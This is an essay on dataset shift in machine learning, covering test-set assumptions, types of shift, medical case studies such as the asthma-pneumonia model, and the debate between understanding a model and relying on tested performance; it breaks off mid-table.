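# Predictive accuracy, dataset shift and the case for understanding a deployed model

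## What a test score measures and how data can shift

A predictive model is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes a description of a case, such as a patient's age and blood tests, and returns a prediction about something nobody knows yet, such as whether the patient will develop an infection. Hospitals use such models to flag patients at risk, lenders to screen applicants, and email providers to filter spam. Before deploying a model, its developers usually judge it by its accuracy on past cases whose outcomes they know. Once deployed, the model makes predictions about new cases, which may differ from the old ones. For example, the patients may be older, the disease rarer or the scanner newer. Researchers call such a difference dataset shift.

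### Training and the held-out test set

Developers start with past cases, each with inputs (written X) and a known outcome, or label (written Y). They usually split the cases at random into two parts. An algorithm trains the model on the larger part, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. A close match on these cases proves little, because a flexible model can fit their chance details as readily as any lasting pattern, a problem called overfitting. The developers therefore keep the smaller part, called the held-out test set, out of training. The test accuracy is the share of test cases that the finished model gets right.

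Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the train-test split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new algorithm is now justified largely by beating the best earlier score on a shared test, and this practice has spread from engineering into the empirical sciences.

Let P(X,Y) be the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, which describes how often each combination occurs. A model f has a true error rate, R(f) = P(f(X) ≠ Y), which is the chance that it gets a new case from that distribution wrong. Nobody can observe R(f) directly, but if the n cases in the test set are independent draws from P(X,Y), the model's error rate on them is an unbiased estimate of R(f). The estimate may be too high or too low for a particular sample, but it is right on average. Lecture notes from the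 University of British Columbia use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance of missing by more than ε at 2·exp(−2nε²), so large misses become exponentially rarer as the test set grows. For a thousand cases and a margin of five percentage points, the bound is about 1.3%.

The guarantee has two conditions. The first is that the test cases have not influenced the model. Another University of British Columbia lecture calls this the golden rule of machine learning and compares it to not seeing the exam beforehand. A competitor who submits many models and keeps whichever scores best on the same hidden cases gradually breaks this rule. Google warned of this in a blog post on prediction contests, noting that the score is accurate only while the model stays independent of the held-out data.

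The other condition is harder to secure by discipline. To read a test score as a forecast, one has to assume that the test set follows the same distribution as deployment data, the cases the model is used on. The training and test sets both come from the same past data. If those data cover mostly young patients, so does the test set. If one scanner took all the images, the test images share its quirks. Collecting more test cases of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on past data, but it does not make past data more like deployment data. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), the first book-length collection on the subject, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues observe that textbook methods assume the two distributions are the same, and that probably any analysis of real-world data runs into trouble with this assumption.

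### Which part of the distribution changes

In the broad sense, dataset shift is any difference in P(X,Y) between past data and deployment data. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) settled on this definition after finding half a dozen names for the same idea, and some names that different authors used for different ideas. Doctors sometimes use the term more narrowly. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, applies it only to mismatches that make a system underperform. The broad definition is easier to use in practice because people can often establish that data have changed well before they know whether the change does any harm, and some changes do none.

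The joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, and P(X|Y) is the probability of the inputs given the outcome. The main types of shift differ in which factor of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the lung cancer risk for a person with a given smoking habit.

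In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays as it was. A disease becomes rarer, say, while those who have it show the same symptoms as before. (Moreno-Torres and Storkey both call this prior probability shift.)

In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. In the simplest case, P(X) stays fixed while P(Y|X) changes, so new cases look like the old ones but the same inputs now imply a different probability of the outcome. Both distributions can also change together, as happened at the University of Michigan Hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospital was using a widely sold model from the software company Epic Systems to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and switched it off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, explain that the pandemic had changed the patient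 population and with it the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

Whether a change is covariate shift or label shift depends on the direction of causation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems in which the inputs X cause the outcome Y, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift for those in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. The distinction matters because label shift can also change P(Y|X). By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X), so when a disease becomes rarer, the probability of disease given a cough falls, even if people with and without the disease cough as often as before. Someone who tracked only P(Y|X) would mistake this for concept shift and might look for a biological change that had not happened.

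Both factors can also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought this less common than the simpler types of shift, and in 2012 judged such shifts "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". In each simpler type, one factor stays fixed, which lets us apply knowledge from past data to deployment data. If neither stays fixed, past labels put no limit on what the new cases might be like.

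### Where shift comes from

Some shift is present from the first day because of how the past cases were collected. For example, a street survey misses people who have trouble walking, and a specialist clinic sees the severe cases. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe this with a variable s that equals 1 when a case enters the collection, so past data follow P(X,Y | s=1) instead of P(X,Y). Selection causes no shift if the chance of entering depends on neither the inputs nor the outcome. It can cause covariate shift if that chance depends only on the inputs, label shift if it depends only on the outcome, and any type of shift if it depends on both.

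Even data that were collected soundly can become outdated. Treatments improve, populations age, and in some fields people adapt to evade the model, as when spammers rewrite their messages until the filter lets them through. Finlayson and colleagues' supplement to the letter cites an English study in which predictions of heart disease drifted away from the true rates over the years, most likely because doctors had begun to prescribe statins widely.

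The same supplement describes several cases in which the records changed but the patients did not. One model predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its performance dropped suddenly when the hospital replaced its record software, CareVue, with MetaVision, which stored the same measurements in a slightly different form. After researchers adjusted the input data, the model worked with both. In claims from over 18 million American adults, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by more than 20% as soon as insurers moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes. After payment rules changed, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight while the recorded death rate among these patients fell, which suggests that hospitals were now coding milder cases. A model that relies on diagnostic codes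 would treat these coding changes as changes in disease.

Using a model can also change the data. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so the applicants one model rejects are missing from the next model's training data. Credit analysts call the attempt to fill in this missing data reject inference. In a hospital, if staff act on a warning and prevent the illness, the record shows a warning with no illness after it, and a later analyst may count it as a false alarm. A model can also change how its users work. Finlayson and colleagues cite software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Some later studies found that radiologists who relied on the marks became less sensitive to disease.

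### Two worked examples

Suppose that a model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and for 75% of older ones. In past data 80% of patients are under 65, so the test accuracy is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 75% = 91%.

The hospital then uses the model on a ward where only 30% of patients are under 65:

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 75% = 81%.

The model has not changed, and it is as accurate as before for each age group. Overall accuracy fell ten points because the average now gives more weight to older patients, for whom the model was always less accurate. This is the mildest form of covariate shift. A developer who had reported the two groups separately and knew the new age mix could have predicted the 81%. Importance weighting extends this calculation to many inputs at once. But the prediction assumes that the model is still 75% accurate for older patients on the new ward. If they are frailer than the older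 patients in past data, or if the disease takes a different course in them, the true figure could be lower, and the developer could not work that out from the old scores.

The second example is a label shift, and this time accuracy rises. A test detects 80% of people who are ill and correctly clears 95% of people who are healthy. The developers measured its accuracy where 10% of people were ill, but a clinic uses it where 1% are.

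| Per 10,000 people | 10% ill | 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with an alarm | 800 | 80 |
| Ill, no alarm | 200 | 20 |
| Healthy, with an alarm | 450 | 495 |
| Healthy, no alarm | 8,550 | 9,405 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 64% | 14% |

Accuracy goes up, because there are more healthy people and the test is better at clearing the healthy than at catching the ill. Yet six alarms in seven are now false. Staff who follow up each one will find little, and a manager who tracks accuracy alone will see an improvement. (A test that never raised an alarm would do better still on that measure: 99%.)

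Shifts in deployed systems are rarely so simple. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports on software deployed at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal images caught, fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 at the hospital. Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training set and 27.9% of the hospital's test cases, so label shift must account for part of the fall. We can only guess how much. If the two components of the score were equal in development, and the development test had the same mix as the training set, the change in mix alone would lower the F1 score to about 0.74. Other causes would have to explain the rest, and the paper suggests several, including different scanners, a different range of diseases and the extra clinical information available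 to the hospital's radiologists. Many of the missed cases were rib or collarbone fractures, which made up 0.46% of the training examples.

### Other measures, and what a model has learned

Since accuracy can rise while a test becomes less useful, evaluators also use other measures, and shift affects them differently. Many models give each case a score instead of a yes or no. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC compares one ill person with one healthy person at a time, it does not depend on how common the illness is, and pure label shift does not change it. In Finlayson and colleagues' supplement, a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes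 had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital where its developers built it and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. Unless the drop was due to chance, the two hospitals must have differed in more than the frequency of bad outcomes.

Declines on outside data are common, though most are smaller than that one. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology, in which 81% did worse on data from elsewhere and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that in the 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on images chosen to reflect the variety of clinical practice. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for each diagnosis, so it does not depend on how common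 each diagnosis is. The images themselves had changed, and some of the diagnoses had never appeared in training.

A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk should turn out to have the disease. Calibration is more fragile than ranking. If the test in the second example had printed "64% likely to be ill" beside every alarm, it would have been well calibrated where the developers measured it but fifty percentage points too high in the clinic, even though its AUROC was the same in both places.

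None of these measures shows which patterns a model uses to make its predictions. Finlayson and colleagues' supplement describes a model that detected hip fractures in X-ray images but depended heavily on factors such as the make of the scanner and the date the scan was ordered. Its performance dropped significantly when researchers compared patients who were alike in these respects. Such patterns are shortcuts, which predict the outcome in past data but may not hold in deployment. When the training set and the held-out test set come from the same hospital's records, a shortcut works equally well on both, so relying on it does not lower the test score.

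One way to look for shortcuts is to read the model. In a comprehensible model, such as a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree, a person can follow and check each step from input to prediction. Nobody can read a large neural network this way, because it has millions of internal numbers or more. For such models, researchers have built post-hoc explanation methods, which are separate procedures applied after training to explain a prediction, for instance by colouring the parts of an X-ray that influenced it most. These explanations describe the model's calculation without showing it, so the reader has to ask whether the description is accurate.

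The philosopher David Corfield, in *Projection and Projectability*, a chapter of the 2009 book, treats dataset shift as an instance of the old problem of induction, the question of what it is about certain features of things that lets people confidently project a correlation to other times and places. People can't settle that question with the test score, because it comes from the old time and place. The computer scientist Alex Freitas wants people to read the model and judge whether its patterns make sense. Others rely on wider testing; Storkey's chapter already described it as negligent, in most cases, to deploy a model without first checking it in the environment where it will work. Statisticians have methods for detecting the shift and correcting for it. All three groups accept that deployment data may differ from past data. They disagree about whether a person must understand what a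 model has learned before relying on it there, or whether enough testing and correction can make that understanding unnecessary.

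## The case for understanding a model before trusting it

Freitas argues in the position paper *Comprehensible Classification Models* (*SIGKDD Explorations*, 2014) that people should be able to understand a model before they rely on it, because its test score does not cover the cases they care about most. A held-out test set contains past cases whose outcomes are already known, so nobody needs a model to predict them. The predictions that matter are for future cases, which may follow a different distribution. Someone who can understand the model can examine the patterns behind its predictions and use their knowledge of the field to judge whether those patterns are likely to last.

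A radiologist who could see that the hip-fracture model depended on the make of the scanner would expect it to fail once the hospital bought a new machine. The same radiologist would expect a rule about a break in the outline of the bone to work next year and in other hospitals. The radiologist could be wrong, and Freitas claims only that reading a model may show whether its patterns will last.

He also concedes that accuracy is sometimes enough. A spam filter is a plausible case, since its mistakes do little harm and its users soon notice them. But he complains that research on dataset shift ignores comprehensibility. The complaint has some merit, because correcting for covariate shift assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same, and data from before the shift cannot show whether it will. Someone who can see which relation the model relies on, and who knows something about what causes that relation,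 has at least some basis for judging whether it will hold.

### The tank story

Freitas illustrates the danger with a well-known machine learning story, though he doubts that it ever happened. In the story, researchers trained a classifier to tell photographs with tanks from those without. It seemed to work, but the two sets of photographs had been taken in different weather, and the classifier had learned to recognise the sky.

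Gwern Branwen collected dozens of versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. The versions disagree about whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether the network detected clouds, shadows or differences in how the film was developed, and how the researchers discovered their mistake. The earliest printed version Branwen found is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who already call the story a legend. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman describes a separate search in which he ruled out one promising dataset as too recent, because the story was in print by 1992.

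The tank story may come from two events in the 1960s. Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a system that recognised tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk on a tank-detecting network at about that time and suggesting that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen guesses that Fredkin was commenting on Kanal's work, and that people who retold the exchange turned his suggestion into a finding. Branwen found no sign that anyone ever confirmed the suggestion. An early report from Kanal's project even describes a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness.

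Branwen accepts that badly collected data can mislead a model but thinks the story exaggerates the problem. In a 2011 comparison that the essay cites, a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when researchers tested it on a different collection of images. That is a large loss, but the classifier had still learned something about cars.

The essay also contains a first-hand account of a real case, in which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was developing a classifier for 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, an image that highlights the areas with the most influence on a prediction, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. The case supports Freitas's worry more than his remedy, because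 a saliency map is a post-hoc explanation and Dietterich found the shortcut without a comprehensible model.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In a better-documented case from medicine, a comprehensible model did expose the problem. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. A program that learned if-then rules was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule predicted a lower risk of dying for pneumonia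 patients with a history of asthma than for pneumonia patients in general.

The rule was true of the data. Doctors considered these patients to be at very high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. According to the lecture slides *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017), asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. But the hospital needed to know how likely such a patient was to die if it did not admit them. If it had used the model to decide, it might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that kept their death rate low. Using the model would then have caused concept shift. The held-out test set could not have revealed this, because the asthmatics in it had received the same intensive care.

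The researchers decided to use logistic regression on patients instead of the neural networks. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in a network, such as removing that input or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received especially aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

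The researchers could not read the networks, so this reasoning depends on their assumption that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern as the rule program. The assumption is reasonable, but the harm was only foreseen, since no hospital used the networks to turn patients away.

### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a method designed to be both accurate and readable. A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the values it reads off the curves. Their version also has terms for a few pairs of inputs:

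g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p, and g converts it to log odds, log(p/(1−p)). The constant β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs, viewable as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no fᵢⱼ terms. The training algorithm fits the curves first, then ranks the possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they account for and keeps the best ones.

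A doctor could check a prediction by hand. A baseline risk of about 10% corresponds to log odds of −2.2. On the model's graphs, being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If the fever adds exactly 1 and every other term is zero, the total is −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% risk of death.

The dataset had 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The finished model had 56 terms, one for each input and ten for pairs of inputs. Its AUROC on the held-out test set was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. On this dataset, then, using a model that people could read meant giving up little or no accuracy.

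The graph for asthma clearly showed a lower risk for patients who had it. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a scientific meeting, Caruana writes that the old neural network had probably also learned the chest pain pattern and a similar one for heart disease. The rule program had no rules about either condition, so reading its rules could not reveal these patterns. The researchers had been right to fear patterns they did not know about. Their experience also shows the limits of reading one model to learn about another, since the two may not learn the same patterns.

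The graphs also exposed a fault in the records. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, and when the authors investigated, they found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently treated every rate in that range as normal and entered it as zero.

### Repairing the model

The model adds its terms together, so a person can change one without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They centre every term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower predictions overall.

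The editor cannot work out from the records how much asthma should raise the risk, so that number has to come from medical knowledge. Asthmatics in the past data did die less often, so a model that ignores this pattern should, if anything, do slightly worse on the held-out test set. A developer who looked only at the test score would therefore have a reason to leave the dangerous pattern in.

Whether the pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients under the care they normally receive, and asthmatics normally receive intensive care. But the model needs repair before doctors use it to choose a treatment.

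However, a curve does not show what caused its shape. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves reflect correlations, and that some would change if they retrained the model with different inputs. They could not explain why the curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement or a change of insurance, and the second might reflect how doctors treat the very old, or chance. The asthma pattern was easier to judge because it contradicted medical knowledge. A misleading pattern that matched doctors' expectations would be harder to catch.

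### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

Instead of building a comprehensible model, a developer could keep the neural network and add a method that explains its predictions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) rejects this approach for decisions with serious consequences. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret, and argues that a post-hoc explanation of such a model must be wrong in some cases. If the explanation always matched the model, people could use it and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has little reason to trust the explanation or the model.

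An explanation can match most of a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Suppose that a model predicts from age and criminal record whether someone released from prison will be arrested again. In the American data that Rudin has studied, both inputs correlate with race, so an explanation that mentions only race could match most of the model's predictions even though the model does not use race. This matters for dataset shift because the correlation between race and criminal record may differ in a new population. Someone who relied on the explanation would then expect the wrong predictions from the model.

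Saliency maps show which part of an image influences the network, but not how the network uses it. In Rudin's example, the maps explaining the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same photograph look essentially the same. And when a black box with a separate explanation model goes wrong, its developers have to troubleshoot both models.

Rudin would make the model readable from the start. An algorithm called CORELS, which she helped to develop, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

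(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm includes an extra rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Given records from Broward County, Florida, the algorithm produced three rules for predicting arrest within two years. They predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The model predicts no arrest for everyone else.

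According to Rudin, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in American courts that considers more than 130 factors. A judge who reads the list can see that it ignores how serious the current crime is. Rudin reports that COMPAS ignores this too, but its workings are secret and many judges may not know. Her comparison is good evidence that COMPAS was no more accurate than the list on one county's past data, but it does not test which would stay more accurate in another county or decade.

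Rudin also discusses a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on some images, which marked the type of X-ray machine. She writes that the problem could not have gone unnoticed if the model had been comprehensible, or even just explained. This example and the case of Dietterich's insects partly support people who defend explanations, because an explanation can reveal one shortcut without being faithful enough to rule out others. Rudin's objection is strongest against people who treat an explanation as proof that a model is sound.

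She admits that comprehensible models take more work. Developers need experts who know which inputs and constraints make sense, and finding the best short model is computationally hard. She thinks this work is worth it when the stakes are high, because a flawed model would do more harm. She also disputes the common belief that comprehensible models are usually less accurate. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a comprehensible model performs equally well. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the comprehensible alternatives are.

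### What it means to trust a model

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton questions whether trust requires understanding. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he argues that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and understanding it serves no purpose. People may feel more at ease with a model they understand, but that does not make the model more reliable.

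Lipton's own reply is that a test score measures success at one goal, while the people who deploy the model may have another. His example is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. It may predict accurately and still carry over racial bias from past records. Police who follow its forecasts may also send more officers to neighbourhoods they already watch too closely. One can therefore trust the forecasts without trusting the model to guide patrols. The pneumonia networks had a similar defect, because they predicted deaths under existing care, while the hospital wanted to know whom it could safely treat at home.

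Unrepresentative data can also make the goals diverge. A later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that labels every orange object a basketball would do well on held-out images from that dataset but would presumably mislabel pumpkins.

Lipton's objection still holds when developers can express the real goal as a score and collect suitable test cases, because they can then measure how well the model meets that goal. A few photographs of pumpkins would expose the basketball classifier's flaw without anyone having to read the model. The case for reading a model is strongest when nobody can run the decisive test, as with the pneumonia model. That test would mean sending asthmatic patients home and counting the deaths, and Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to alter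 patients' care to collect better data.

Lipton is just as critical of loose claims that a model is comprehensible. Such a claim might mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, or only that they can understand each part. He argues that a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include signs of old age or weak immunity.

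Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. Their article shows only the six terms that added most to the risk for each of three patients. An expert could read any term in the model, but with so many, a harmful one could remain because nobody had looked at it.

Lipton also warns against giving up accuracy just to make a model acceptable. Transparent models may win doctors' trust in the short term, he writes, but insisting on them could hinder the longer-term goal of better health care.

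## The case for trusting tested performance without understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still cannot fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. They accept such treatments because patients who take them do better. Some philosophers and medical researchers would accept predictive models on the same terms. They argue that the best way to learn how a model will perform on unfamiliar cases is to test it on such cases, and that studying how it works is a poor substitute.

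### London's argument from medicine

Grote (*The Allure of Simplicity*, 2023) credits the philosopher Alex John London with first setting out this position for medicine, in 2019. London agrees that an explanation is a good reason for trust in some fields. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will carry its load, because engineers know the relevant causes well. Medical knowledge is patchier, and doctors who relied on a plausible theory have sometimes harmed their patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than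 the comparison group.

London concludes that in medicine a careful test is usually better evidence than an explanation. He adds that doctors' own judgement is opaque. An experienced doctor adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses, often without being able to say how. A less accurate model also misses more disease or sends more healthy people for further tests. Unless some other benefit to patients makes up for this, London writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, 2023).

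This is a serious problem for Freitas, who wants experts to read a model and judge whether its patterns will last. They would rely on the same kind of theory that misled the surgeons. A surgeon who believed in removing more tissue might have read a model in which smaller operations did just as well, and deleted that pattern even though it was correct.

London also draws a different lesson from the asthma case. The pneumonia model correctly predicted the risk of death under normal care. It could not show whether an asthmatic could safely go home, because the records left out the patients' treatment. London would therefore approve a model only for the specific decision on which people have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. That restriction would have kept the pneumonia model out of admission decisions. But someone has to notice that the tested question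 differs from the real one, and in the 1990s the researchers noticed because they had read a rule about asthma.

### Reliability as a reason for belief

London's argument leaves open what entitles a doctor to believe a particular prediction. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, answer with a version of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. On this theory, people can trust their eyesight without knowing any optics. Likewise, hospital staff may trust a program's chemotherapy dose recommendations if the program usually gets doses right.

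Durán and Jongsma suggest four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable:

- its developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- its results hold up when researchers vary the model's assumptions
- similar programs have a record of success
- experts in the field have examined and endorsed it

They doubt that an explanation could do this, because the algorithm that produces it may be as opaque as the model. Like Rudin's similar objection, this one applies to post-hoc explanations but not to a model that people can read directly.

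Durán and Jongsma would add transparency to their evidence of reliability. At one point they call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it. They acknowledge in *Response to our reviewers* that several commentators questioned reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

On their account, reliability also depends on where people use the program. They note that IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A good record in one hospital is therefore weak evidence about another, and it becomes weaker evidence about the same hospital as conditions change. A reliabilist who takes dataset shift seriously has to keep gathering new evidence.

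Even a well-founded belief does not settle what to do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma accept that both could be acting reasonably. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They begin with this gap between believing a result and being right to act on it.

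### What people want from an explanation

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether opacity is the real problem. She argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as assurance that a model will not fail in use or does not discriminate. Once they name the aim, they can look for the most direct way to achieve it. For instance, an auditor can check whether a model makes more mistakes about women than about men by comparing its error rates for the two groups.

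The medical researcher Nigam Shah makes a similar argument in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), saying that "judicious testing should be enough" for medical models. He describes a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. A doctor who learned this might stop trusting the model, since priests do not cause deaths. But Shah argues that if the doctor only needs to know when to call the family, it is enough that the model was right nine times out of the last ten.

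That is a fair defence of the model in the hospital that produced the record. It is weaker elsewhere, because the model would have less information to use in a hospital where few patients ask for a priest. Nobody could learn this from the nine correct predictions alone, but anyone who had seen the explanation could have guessed it.

But explanations can also make people trust a model too much. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned of this in a 2021 article, in which they called current explanation methods a "false hope" for health care. Hatherley and colleagues, who cite the article, give the example of a breast scan on which an explanation method highlights the region that most influenced a high-risk prediction. The region may look medically relevant, but the highlighting gives a doctor who disagrees with the prediction little reason to change their mind.

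Highlighting may not depend on what the model has learned. Grote describes a 2018 experiment in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues made saliency maps for a trained network and for one with random settings. With several popular methods, the two networks' maps often barely differed. Other researchers later found the same problem in medical models. A doctor could be reassured by such a map even though an untrained network could have produced it.

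Comprehensible models can cause overconfidence too. Stanford HAI reports a Microsoft experiment in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments after seeing a model's prediction, and some could also see how the model calculated it. When an apartment was unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the people who could see the calculation were less suspicious of the model's mistaken price and deferred to it more than those who could not. Unusual cases become more common after a shift in the inputs, so users then have more need to be suspicious.

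### Behaviour certificates

The most systematic version of the argument for testing comes from Max Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, starts from the idea that people always trust a model to do something in particular. He calls this a trust contract. It specifies the data on which the model must work, the tasks it must perform and what counts as success. How far a person should trust the model is then the probability

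P(the model fulfils the contract | B),

where B is all the evidence about how the model behaves.

Shen calls each piece of that evidence a behaviour certificate, which pairs an observation with a conclusion about the model's behaviour. For example, a score on the held-out test set supports the conclusion that the model will do about as well on further data of the same kind. Shen points out that developers of early medical models often tested on data from one hospital and concluded that the model would work in another, which the test, though sound, did not show.

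Other certificates deal with shift directly. Developers can test a model on data from outside the training distribution, such as images from another scanner or rotated copies of familiar images. They can also train a model to guarantee that its average error will stay below some limit for any distribution within a stated mathematical distance of past data. Such a guarantee can be correct and still be of little use, because nobody knows in advance whether deployment data will stay within that distance. Shen therefore suggests grading every certificate from one to five on correctness, relevance to the contract and how easily people can understand it.

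He then argues that interpretability may help but is not necessary for trust. Trust depends on what a model does, and someone who can run the model at will can measure that on any data and any task. He also argues that interpretability is not sufficient, at least for complicated models. Programmers test their software even after reading every line, and regulators do not approve a drug just because the theory behind it sounds right.

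The second claim is convincing. The first is true by definition if "any data" includes the data the model will receive in use, but a hospital cannot test a model on next year's patients in advance. Shen recognises that a developer can estimate performance directly only when data that match the contract are available, and otherwise has to infer it from other evidence. Preparing for a future shift always involves some inference, and Shen allows that interpreting a model can help with this. It may take less data than testing, and it can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in the contract. In one of his examples, an analysis finds that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it. A developer who knew that would know which photographs to test next.

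### From the held-out test set to the randomised trial

In practice, developers who rely on testing can work through a series of increasingly demanding checks.

| Step | What happens | What it can expose | What it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Developers test the model on cases held back at random from past data | Overfitting | Any dataset shift |
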